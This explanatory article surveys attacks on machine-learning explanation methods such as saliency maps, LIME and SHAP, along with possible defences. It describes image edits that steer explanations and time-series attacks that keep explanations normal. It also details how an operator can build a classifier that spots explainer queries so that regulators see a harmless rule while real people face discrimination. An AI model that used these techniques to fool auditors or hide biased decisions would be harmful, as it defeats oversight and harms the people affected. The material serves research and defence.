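# Tampering with AI explanations: how explanation systems are attacked and how they can be protected

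## How AI explanations are produced and where they can be tampered with

A bank that uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications may give each refused applicant a reason, such as low income or high debts. The model usually produces only a score. A separate piece of software, the explainer, works out which details of the application lowered the score, and the bank turns that result into the reason the applicant reads. Work on such methods is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Applicants may use the reasons to decide what to change before they reapply, and auditors may check them for signs of discrimination. Both groups rely on the explainer, which other people can manipulate, often without changing any of the model's decisions.

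The reason an applicant receives for a decision depends on every part of the explanation pipeline, which consists of the input, model, reference data, explainer, settings and display. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 euros a year and owes 12,000. Her application is the input, and the bank's model gives it 23 points, below the required 30. Many explainers then compare her with reference data, a sample of ordinary applicants, to find what sets her apart. Someone chooses the explainer's settings, such as how many reasons it may return. The display is the letter or web page that ranks, rounds and words the result. Changing the reference data or the display can alter the explanation without changing her score. If the bank picks wealthier reference applicants, her income looks worse. If the web page hides the top item, she takes the next one for the main cause.

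Most published attacks aim at post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model. In *SoK*, a systematisation of these attacks, Noppel and Wressnegger trace the weakness to that separation. Because the prediction and the explanation come from different computations, an attacker can make them disagree.

### Gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP

Three explainers recur throughout the literature on attacks. Each returns a feature attribution, a score for every input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to a prediction. A toy version of the bank's model is enough to show how they differ. With income and debt in thousands of euros, let it compute

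score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt

so that the applicant above gets 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 points.

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. In the toy model the derivatives are 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, so debt gets the larger attribution. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels. Such a network's score for a class is a highly non-linear function of the image, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with the derivatives as its weights. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as a heat map called a saliency map. Computing the derivatives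 takes one backward pass through the network and requires access to its internal parameters.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's answer using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes altered copies of a case by removing parts of it, such as words in a text or patches in an image. It then collects the model's answer to each copy and fits a simple linear model to those answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

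Suppose an applicant's file carries two marks, a missed payment and a recent change of address, and a model puts the probability of refusal at 0.9. Without the missed payment the probability falls to 0.4, without the change of address to 0.8, and with neither mark to 0.3. The formula 0.3 + 0.5 × (missed payment) + 0.1 × (change of address) fits all four probabilities, and the missed payment comes out as the main reason. If the probability with neither mark were 0.7, no linear formula would fit all four, and which ones it matched best would depend on the weight given to each copy of the file. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the operator sets the width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the case, that no faithful linear explanation exists.

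"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also showed that a sound explanation can reveal a flaw in a classifier that looks trustworthy from its accuracy alone. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, but LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

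SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known; in practice explainers often estimate it by filling in the remaining features from the reference data. With n features, the attribution of feature i is its Shapley value

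φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Each term in the right-hand bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i joins the features already known. The factor in front averages these changes over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

Say that the reference applicants earn 40,000 euros on average and owe 8,000. The toy model then gives 32 points before anything is known about the applicant, 27 once her income is known, 28 if only her debt is known, and 23 with both. Income accounts for −5 points in either order and debt for −4. The two add up to −9, exactly the difference between her 23 points and the baseline of 32. Lundberg and Lee call this sum rule local accuracy, and they prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it together with two further conditions.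 (Their corollary for linear models prints the model's constant, here 20, as the baseline. Starting from 20, the −9 would lead to 11 points instead of her 23. With that baseline the sum rule holds only if the feature averages, each multiplied by its weight in the model, add up to zero.)

The averaging matters when features interact. If a model deducts ten points only from people with both low income and high debt, and the reference applicant has neither, the whole deduction is attributed to whichever feature is added second. SHAP averages over the two orders and assigns five points of the deduction to each feature. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the values from samples or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

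For the same model and the same application, gradient saliency thus ranks the applicant's debt first, while SHAP ranks her income first. Both results are correct, because gradient saliency measures sensitivity to a small change and SHAP measures departure from the reference data. If the reference applicants had earned 32,000 and owed 6,000 on average, SHAP would also have ranked debt first. An organisation may therefore be able to get a convenient reason just by choosing the method or the reference data.

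### Faithfulness and integrity

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. Explanation integrity means that the stated model, data and method produced the explanation and nobody altered it afterwards. An explanation can have one without the other.

Suppose the bank caps the deduction for debt at ten points. For an applicant who owes 12,000 euros, the derivative with respect to debt is zero, because slightly more or less debt would not change her score. Gradient saliency, run without tampering, therefore gives no weight to debt, even though debt lowered her score by ten points. The explanation has full integrity but is wrong about why she was refused. Conversely, a bank could skip the explainer and write "income too low" on every refusal. This reason would sound plausible and be true for some applicants, even though no explainer produced it.

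*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, recommends digital signatures for explanations. A valid signature lets the recipient check that nobody changed the explanation after the bank signed it. It does not show that the bank ran the explainer it named, or that this explainer is faithful.

Someone who sees only the finished explanation can judge it only by how sensible it looks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how reliable that judgement is by destroying what the maps were supposed to explain. They took Inception v3, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, block by block from the output end. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change greatly during this process. In a separate experiment on smaller image sets, they trained networks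 on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the false labels, reaching over 95% accuracy in training, but did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation. Their maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input had mixed results. The signs of their attributions lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as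 the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the test photo was still visible in their maps. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the outline of the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

The output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data, also looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Viewers expect a classifier to focus on the object, so when a map shows the object's outline, they take it for the reason behind the decision. This also matters for integrity, because if a map from a network with random weights can pass for one from the trained network, nobody can tell by looking which model produced it.

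The randomisation tests can only rule a method out. Passing shows that a method reacts to the model's weights, but not that it reacts correctly, and the tests do not check individual explanations for tampering. Researchers still use them to screen methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer version to the maps of a newer type of image classifier and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

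### What attackers control and what they want

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks first by what the attacker can change. In input manipulation, the attacker can change the input being explained, usually within limits. The change may have to be too small to notice, stay inside one patch of an image, or work unmodified on every input. In model manipulation, the attacker can change the model's parameters or replace the model, but the result must pass the checks made before deployment. Depending on those checks, the altered model must be about as accurate as the original or, more strictly, give the same answers, including the same mistakes. In system manipulation, the attacker controls the whole pipeline and can keep the original model for predictions while taking the explanations from another source. Comparing predictions will not reveal this change.

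In the loan case, different parties control these levels. The applicant controls her own application, the outside firm that trained the model controls its parameters, and the bank controls the pipeline as a whole. Since the bank also issues the explanation, it may be the one that falsifies it.

Integrity guarantees do not cover the three levels equally. After a small edit to an image, the stated explainer still runs on the stated model and returns an unaltered result, so the guarantee holds even though the explanation is misleading. The guarantee also holds when the operator declares a manipulated model as its own. Integrity guarantees help most against interference with the rest of the pipeline and against the secret replacement of one model with another.

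Attackers also differ in what they know. Pachl and colleagues found that most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explainer in use, which suggests that the likely attackers are developers and malicious insiders. A later attack did not need this knowledge. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) altered images using only the predictions and explanations that the model returned. On two standard ImageNet classifiers, they obtained very different explanations while the predicted probabilities stayed the same. An attacker may also have more access to the model than the explainer does. LIME treats the model as a black box, but a person who attacks LIME may know all of the model's parameters.

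Noppel and Wressnegger define the attacker's objective by two choices, whether to change or keep the prediction and whether to change or keep the explanation.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | stays | changes | A refusal stands, but the stated reason moves from postcode to income |
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays normal | A fraudulent application gets approval, and its explanation shows nothing unusual |
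| Dual | changes | changes | A fraudulent application gets approval, and its explanation points to a harmless detail |

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) measures the outcome of a prediction-preserving attack by the share of cases whose predicted label stays the same after the change and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after. In a successful attack, the share is high and the similarity is low.

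A defence against one attack objective can help an attacker with a different one. If a defender ensures that similar inputs always receive similar explanations, this obstructs prediction-preserving attacks, which change the explanation but not the prediction. However, an attacker who wants to change the prediction but not the explanation no longer has to work to keep the explanation unchanged. Noppel and Wressnegger also consider the opposite rule, that the explanation must change noticeably whenever the prediction does. This rule helps a dual attacker, who wants to change both, if any different explanation will do. They leave open how far the requirements for defending against different attackers conflict.

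A targeted attack steers the explanation towards one the attacker has chosen, for example one that belongs to a different, genuine case and therefore looks plausible. An untargeted attack only pushes the explanation as far as possible from the original, for example until the highest-ranked features drop out of the top group. Noppel and Wressnegger add semi-targeted attacks, in which the replacement depends on the case. For example, an attacker who has pasted a manipulated patch onto an image may want to suppress the attribution at the patch while leaving the rest of the map unchanged.

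These aims correspond loosely to two kinds of damage. A misleading explanation leads its reader to a wrong conclusion. Pachl and colleagues describe a CT scan on which the diagnosis stays correct but the highlighted region moves, so a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes an industrial plant where a SHAP explanation attributes an anomaly to a single noisy sensor and hides the attack that caused it. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but experiments with people suggest that the deception can work. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, cites a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 crowd workers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. Across 3,500 answers, manipulated explanations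 deceived many of the workers.

An unintelligible explanation does harm because people cannot use it to check the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is visible. If an attacker spreads the attributions that widely, an auditor has nothing definite to object to and an analyst cannot trace the cause of an alarm. That may be enough for an attacker who only needs to delay an investigation or discredit the explainer. The drawback for the attacker is that readers are probably more likely to ask for another explanation when the first is confusing than when it gives a clear but false reason.

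### A second taxonomy, and what both omit

Baniecki and Biecek organise the same field by what the attacker changes: the data, the model, both, or the explanation itself. They list ten common attacks, including three kinds of backdoor that match the objectives above. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input carries a trigger. "Fooling" preserves the prediction, "full disguise" preserves the explanation, and "red-herring" changes both. The two schemes differ on other attacks, such as a biased classifier that gives innocuous answers when an explainer queries it. Noppel and Wressnegger class this as system manipulation, while Baniecki and Biecek class it as a changed model.

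The two schemes also differ in coverage. Noppel and Wressnegger consider only post-hoc explanations of single predictions. Baniecki and Biecek include explanations of a model's overall behaviour and attacks on fairness metrics. They also have a separate category for tampering with the data from which an explainer computes its result, which would fall under the broad category of system manipulation in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme. Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme is more useful for working out what a given attacker could achieve, because it separates access from objective. Baniecki and Biecek's scheme makes it easier to find the component that needs checking.

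Both surveys largely omit models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees. Noppel and Wressnegger exclude them, and Baniecki and Biecek leave them mainly to future work. The larger omission is explanations written as prose. The surveys cover attacks on text classifiers, but the explanations there are still sets of scores or selections of words. Noppel and Wressnegger treat the form of an explanation as a separate matter, and Baniecki and Biecek name language and multimodal systems among the areas that need more work. The closest entry in their list is "trust manipulation", in which the attacker describes the model with misleading rules that still reproduce its predictions well.

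A language model can instead explain a prediction with a paragraph of argument. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers an attacker whose software rewrites that paragraph before it reaches the screen but leaves the prediction unchanged. In Noppel and Wressnegger's terms, this is system manipulation. However, their formal definitions compare explanations by the distance between them, which does not measure how convincing a paragraph is.

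## Saliency maps changed by small edits to an image

An attacker can often change the explanation of an image classifier's prediction by editing only the input image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) first showed, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, that an edit too small to see can change a saliency map without changing the predicted class. They call an explanation fragile if two images that look identical to a person and receive the same label get substantially different explanations.

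Ghorbani and colleagues adapted a known technique that makes a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels slightly. They used it to change the saliency map while keeping the label the same. Their program repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction that changed the map most. Of the images that still received the original label, it kept the one whose map had changed most. No pixel value could change by more than a fixed limit, which was 8 in their main examples, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One variant lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could, and a third shifted the scores towards a region the attacker chose.

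Ghorbani and colleagues tested the first two variants on 512 ImageNet photos that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. Besides gradient saliency, they attacked integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and traces the differences back to the pixels. All three methods were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the least so. The third variant needs a hand-picked region, so they give examples of it instead of averages. In one, the network still recognises a trailer truck, but all three saliency maps now centre on a cloud above it.

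As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, and fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The attacks left far fewer there, but this measure exaggerates the change a viewer would notice, since even harmless noise lowers it so much. The noise roughly preserved the overall shape of the maps, whereas the attack on the centre of mass visibly moved them.

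Influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most, have the same weakness as heat maps. On 200 photos of roses and sunflowers, edits of the same size left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five.

### Steering the map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. Their best-known example is a photo whose explanation, after the edit, spells out "this explanation was manipulated". The edited image x′ comes from minimising

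‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, h the explainer, t the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second holds the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. Ghorbani and colleagues had required only that the label survive. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to keep the probabilities of all the classes.

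The experiments covered six explainers on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly selected images for each. Each run edited one photo so that its explanation would match the map from another. A photo of a dog, for example, received the explanation of a photo of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001, so an operator who monitors only predictions would see nothing unusual. The attack gave comparable results for gradient saliency on three other architectures and also worked on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

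The six explainers included Guided Backpropagation. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, yet an edit to the image could still steer them. A map can therefore depend little on the weights and still depend strongly on small details of the image.

### The cause: curvature

A function of two inputs is enough to show how an output can stand almost still while its explanation reverses. Let

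f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂)

The derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 10 · cos(1000 · x₂). At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 10), so gradient saliency ranks x₂ as ten times as important as x₁. At x₂ ≈ 0.00157 the cosine is zero and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₂ appears irrelevant. This change in x₂ raises the output by only 0.01, and an attacker can cancel that increase by also lowering x₁ by 0.01.

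The sine term adds a ripple that is very low but very steep. The output depends on the ripple's height and the gradient depends on its slope, which can change completely over a distance in which the height barely changes. The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, reaches 10,000 here. For a network with many inputs, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian matrix, H. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a small edit δ changes the gradient by approximately H·δ. In a linear model, H is zero, so no edit can change the gradient.

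They also argue that the problem grows with the number of pixels. In the simplest non-linear model, a single weighted sum w·x passed through a curve, an edit δ changes the gradient in proportion to w·δ. If every pixel moves by the same tiny amount in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the CIFAR-10 images were more resistant. However, this model does not explain how an edit can change the map's shape. Its gradient always points along w, so an edit scales all the attributions by the same factor. The shape can change only in a network whose units respond to different combinations of pixels.

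In such networks, an attacker can also change the explanation with little effect on the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. These directions are the same in the single-sum model but can be at right angles in a deep network.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All images that give a class the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to preserve the prediction moves along the surface. The gradient's direction stays the same if the surface is flat, but a small move is enough to change it if the surface bends sharply. In the two-input example, the gradient turns by 84 degrees.

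Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Their surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore analyse networks with a rounded version of the unit, softplus, which has a parameter β for the sharpness of the bend. For two images p and q on the same surface and near each other, they prove that

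‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length one, λ the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, d the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, and C a constant that depends on the network's weights. A smaller β means a lower limit on how far the explanation can turn. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the limit disappears. The proof covers gradient saliency only, although the experiments suggest that related methods behave in the same way.

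Ghorbani and colleagues stress that gradient saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the sensitivity itself differs greatly between them. The explainer is therefore not malfunctioning. The viewer is wrong to treat the network's sensitivity at one exact image as the reason it recognised a truck.

### Attacks with less access

Ghorbani and Dombrowski needed the network's internal parameters to calculate their edits. The eXIAA attack by Pesce and colleagues does not need these parameters, but it does need a supply of other images. It finds the class that the model ranks second and faintly blends a typical image from that class into the original, at the points that the explainer marks as important. The attack takes a single step, but the attacker cannot choose the resulting map.

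The attack's success depends heavily on the classifier. Pesce and colleagues measured the total change in the map as a percentage of the original and compared it with the effect of random noise at the same settings. At a medium strength, with DeepLIFT SHAP as the explainer, the attack changed the maps of ViT-B16, a transformer network, by 131%, against 74% for noise. On ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, the attack changed them by 63% and noise by 60%, and at the weakest setting noise changed them more than the attack did. The ResNet-18 results therefore mainly confirm that the maps are unstable. Confidence in the predicted class moved by nearly 4 percentage points at the medium setting, several times the effect of noise on the transformer, and by more than 10 points at the strongest settings. Pesce and colleagues judged visibility with a similarity formula, and they say that the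 edits range from unnoticeable to quite visible, depending on the setting.

### An attack on a vision-language model

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, applied the idea to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space and labels an image with the text closest to it. A common way to explain CLIP's choice is a heat map that colours each patch of the image by its similarity to the chosen text. Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches resemble an unrelated text while the image as a whole keeps its label. In one example, CLIP still labels the image "bench", but the heat map highlights the background instead of the bench.

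The maps changed less on average than in the examples. Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-ranked patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both groups by the number in at least one. On ImageNet, this ratio fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 for three versions of CLIP. A ratio of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed in place. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photos, the ratio ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, so most of the top patches stayed in place. The class probabilities changed by at most 0.004.

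Babadi and Karimipour describe X-Shift as an attack that needs no access to the model's parameters, but it calculates gradients through the model. An attacker can do that with CLIP because its weights are public. When Babadi and Karimipour tested the attack's components, their own measure showed that the version without the term that targets the explanation moved the map more than the full attack did, although their text concludes the opposite. The experiments show that CLIP's heat maps can change while its prediction stays stable, but not that each part of X-Shift is needed.

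### A changed prediction behind a normal explanation

Analysts sometimes use explanations to detect attacks on predictions, assuming that a manipulated input will produce a strange saliency map. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on signals such as electrocardiograms (ECGs) in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. Their explanation-preserving attack, TSEF, forces the classifier to output a class chosen in advance while keeping the explanation on the part of the signal that justified the original class. The attack requires full knowledge of both the classifier and the explainer, and it can change each value by up to a tenth of the signal's range.

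An ordinary attack on the prediction spreads small changes over the whole signal. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a step of such an attack adds attribution outside the relevant stretch in proportion to the number of data points there. This makes the explanation diffuse, which an analyst may notice. TSEF avoids this by changing the rhythm or trend of only a few connected stretches.

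TSEF and a standard attack called PGD each got the model to predict the chosen class in about 85% of cases on LowVar, an artificial data set, with the explainer TimeX++. Wang and colleagues also scored how well the explanation still picked out the right stretch, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.26 after PGD and 0.85 after TSEF, so a check of the explanations would probably have caught PGD but missed TSEF.

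Such checks fare worse on the ECG data. PGD, which ignored the explainer, succeeded in 95% of cases but left the explanation score at 0.64, the same as random noise that rarely changed the prediction. The score therefore gave no clear sign of the attack. TSEF raised the score to 0.71.

### Different meanings of "robust"

A defence needs a definition of the property it protects. Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use the same phrase for different properties. They sort the definitions by which pairs of inputs should have related explanations and how close those explanations must be.

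Under the definition that best fits prediction-preserving attacks, the explanations for two inputs that are at most δ apart and receive the same label may differ by at most ε. A Lipschitz bound requires that the explanations differ by no more than K times the distance between the inputs. Within a radius δ, a Lipschitz bound therefore satisfies the first definition with ε = K·δ. The converse does not hold, because the first definition allows the explanation to change suddenly between two almost identical images, as long as the change is at most ε.

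| Inputs compared | Requirement | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, or nearby pairs | Difference at most K times the distance | One use of the term "attributional robustness" |
| Nearby pairs with the same predicted class | Difference at most ε | Another use of "attributional robustness"; also the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Nearby pairs of any class | Difference at most ε | Work by Levine and colleagues, who give the property no name |

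Two systems can therefore both count as "attributionally robust" and offer different protection. The numbers matter as much as the definition. The gradient of the two-input function above satisfies a Lipschitz bound with K = 10,000, which is too loose to be useful. It also matters how the distance between maps is measured. In the noise experiment of Ghorbani and colleagues, the top 1,000 pixels changed but the general shape of the map did not.

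Whether a definition includes the class matters when choosing a defence. Near the boundary between two classes, an explanation for "dog" and one for "cat" explain different predictions, so Noppel and Wressnegger argue that larger differences must be allowed there. A rule that ignores the class would also count the outcome of TSEF as good behaviour. An explainer that returns the same map for every image satisfies every definition in the table, so robustness does not show that an explanation is faithful.

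Some authors prove their property only around one input, while others prove it for all inputs. A radius δ that works for one image may be too large for another, and Noppel and Wressnegger describe a case in which no radius above zero works for both images.

### Smoothing, and its cost in faithfulness

The most direct remedy is to smooth the explainer without changing the model's predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus, with β around 1, replaces every ReLU. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. For a network with one layer, the two methods are equivalent apart from the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. For deep networks they give similar-looking maps, but SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus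 method needs only one.

On images manipulated to fool the plain explainer, both methods recovered a map close to the original. A disagreement between the plain and smoothed maps may therefore be a sign of manipulation and is worth investigating. This check will raise false alarms, though, because ordinary noise is enough to disturb plain gradients.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explainer directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on each version, plain and smoothed. The smoothed version's maps resembled the target less, and the edits were as visible or slightly more so. This is evidence that smoothing helps, but the comparison was not quite even. For most of the explainers, the attack on the smoothed (softplus) version ran for 500 steps, against 1,500 for the plain version, and took smaller steps. A smoother function may need fewer steps,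 but a longer attack might also have produced maps closer to the target.

Smoothing makes the map describe the effects of larger input changes instead of tiny ones. With SmoothGrad and noise of standard deviation 0.003, the attribution of x₂ in the two-input example falls from 10 to about 0.11 at x₂ = 0 and stays at zero at the edited point. The explanation is now stable, with x₁ as the main cause at both points. Starting from x₂ = 0, this is right for a change of 1 in either input, because x₁ moves the output by 1 and x₂ by at most 0.01, but wrong for a change of 0.0001, because x₂ then has ten times the effect of x₁. Users may well have had larger changes in mind, but the operator should tell them that the smoothed map describes those.

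The softplus method also has the drawback of explaining a different network from the one that made the decision. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121, they had to use sharper softplus units than for their other networks, with β between 30 and 300, because at lower values the gradient map no longer resembled that of the real network. The defence uses a β of about 1. The researchers also noticed that at small β the gradient maps looked more like those of other methods, including Guided Backpropagation. Anyone who adopts the defence should therefore repeat the randomisation tests on the smoothed maps, although the resemblance does not prove that they respond as little to the network's weights as Guided Backpropagation maps do.

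### Training networks with lower curvature

Training the network itself to have lower curvature avoids the mismatch, because the network being explained is then also the one making the decisions. The bound on the gradient suggests that smoother units or smaller weights would do this. Ghorbani and colleagues recommend training methods that limit a network's non-linearity, and also suggest rounding the inputs to a few fixed levels. They tested neither as a defence, but they did retrain their CIFAR-10 network with softplus units for their measurements, and its accuracy stayed at 73%. This is only mildly encouraging, since the network was small and its accuracy was modest to begin with. Retraining also changes the model's predictions, so an organisation that has already had a model approved may have to seek approval again.

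### Averaging several explainers

If an organisation runs five explainers and shows their average, an edit that fools only one of them changes the average by a fifth as much as it changes that explainer's output. This helps only if the explainers make different mistakes. Integrated gradients, for instance, would give x₂ in the two-input example at most 0.01 if the path starts at zero, because the slopes of the ripple cancel out along the path. That may be part of why it best resisted the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues.

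An attacker who expects the defender to average several maps can target the average directly. The average of differentiable maps is also differentiable, so the formula that Dombrowski and colleagues minimise applies to it unchanged. The attacker does not have to fool every component, only to produce the intended average. It is still unclear whether one small edit can change several maps in the required ways at once, because Dombrowski and colleagues fooled their six explainers with separate edits. SmoothGrad also averages maps, over noisy copies of one image, and it made the attack harder but not impossible.

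The results for CLIP are another reason for caution. Babadi and Karimipour calculated their edits against the similarity map alone, but the maps of three other explainers also shifted. The evidence is weak because these explainers gave blurred maps even for untouched images, but it suggests that explainers of the same model can fail together. Averaging therefore protects mainly against attackers who do not know about it. Keeping the maps separate and having a person examine any conflicts between them may be more useful, although an attacker who moved all the maps in the same direction would also escape this check.

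### Certified bounds

Experiments with known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. A certified bound is a proof that no edit below a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount. The inequality of Dombrowski and colleagues has this form, but it is not a usable certificate. Its constant C involves products of the weights of all the layers and can be enormous for a deep network. It also measures distance along the surface of equal output, while an attacker's edit is limited by the distance between pixel values. In the two-input example, the path along the surface over one full ripple is more than six times as long as the straight line. The upper limit on the change in the explanation can therefore be large even when the edit is invisible.

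Noppel and Wressnegger say the field's most pressing question is which guarantees are possible for post-hoc explanations. Any guarantee will cover only the edits and the model that its proof assumes. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 8 to each pixel value does not cover a conspicuous sticker, and it no longer applies if someone replaces the model with a backdoored one.

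## A biased classifier that hides from LIME and SHAP

The operator of a model can mislead an explainer without changing the case being explained. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered versions of that case, and a model that can distinguish these queries from real cases can treat them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate against real people but apply a harmless rule to the explainer's queries.

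In their scenario, an organisation wants to use a biased model for decisions such as bail or credit, but must first let regulators or customers query it. The regulators cannot look inside the model, so they run LIME or SHAP. The organisation therefore deploys a biased rule b, a harmless rule h and a detector that chooses between them:

e(x) = b(x) if the detector takes x for a real case

e(x) = h(x) if the detector takes x for an explainer's query

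In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compare this attack to the diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. A guarantee of explanation integrity would not expose the trick, as with any manipulated model that its operator declares as its own.

### Why the queries are recognisable

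Both explainers alter features without accounting for how they depend on each other. LIME, in the version that Slack and colleagues attacked, adds random noise to each feature separately, which may change a defendant's two previous convictions to 1.7 or to a negative number. SHAP takes its replacement values from reference data, so each value is usually plausible by itself, but the combination may not be. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja describe a model that takes the size and price of a house as inputs. To explain the model's output for a large house, SHAP keeps the size and fills in prices from other houses, many of them small. The queries then include large houses at very low prices, which the real data do not contain.

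An attacker can train the detector without seeing an auditor's queries. Slack and colleagues took real records, altered a copy of each in the way the explainer would, and labelled the originals "real" and the copies "artificial". They trained a random forest, a standard classifier in which many decision trees vote, to tell the two apart.

Suppose LIME sends 1,000 queries about a refused applicant, and the detector recognises 950 of them as artificial. The biased rule refuses everyone who carries a protected mark p, and the harmless rule refuses everyone who carries an unrelated mark q. Each mark appears in half of the queries, independently of the other and of whether the detector recognises the query. Counting a refusal as 1, the average answer is

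0.95 × q + 0.05 × p

If all queries count equally, LIME fits approximately this linear model, which mostly describes the harmless rule. The explanation therefore shows q as the main reason, although p alone decides what happens to real applicants. LIME actually gives more weight to queries close to the original case, which the detector probably misses most often. However, the 50 missed queries would need 19 times the weight of the others for p to appear as important as q.

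### Experiments on recidivism, crime and credit data

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three public data sets. COMPAS, named after a risk score that some US courts use, covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 places in the United States, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rules used only the protected feature. On COMPAS, the rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. For the first two data sets, the harmless rule used one or two random columns that the researchers added as decoys. For German Credit, it used a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

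Without the switch, both explainers ranked the protected feature as most important. The table shows how often the attack removed it from first place in cases held back from training.

| Data set | Protected feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
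| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

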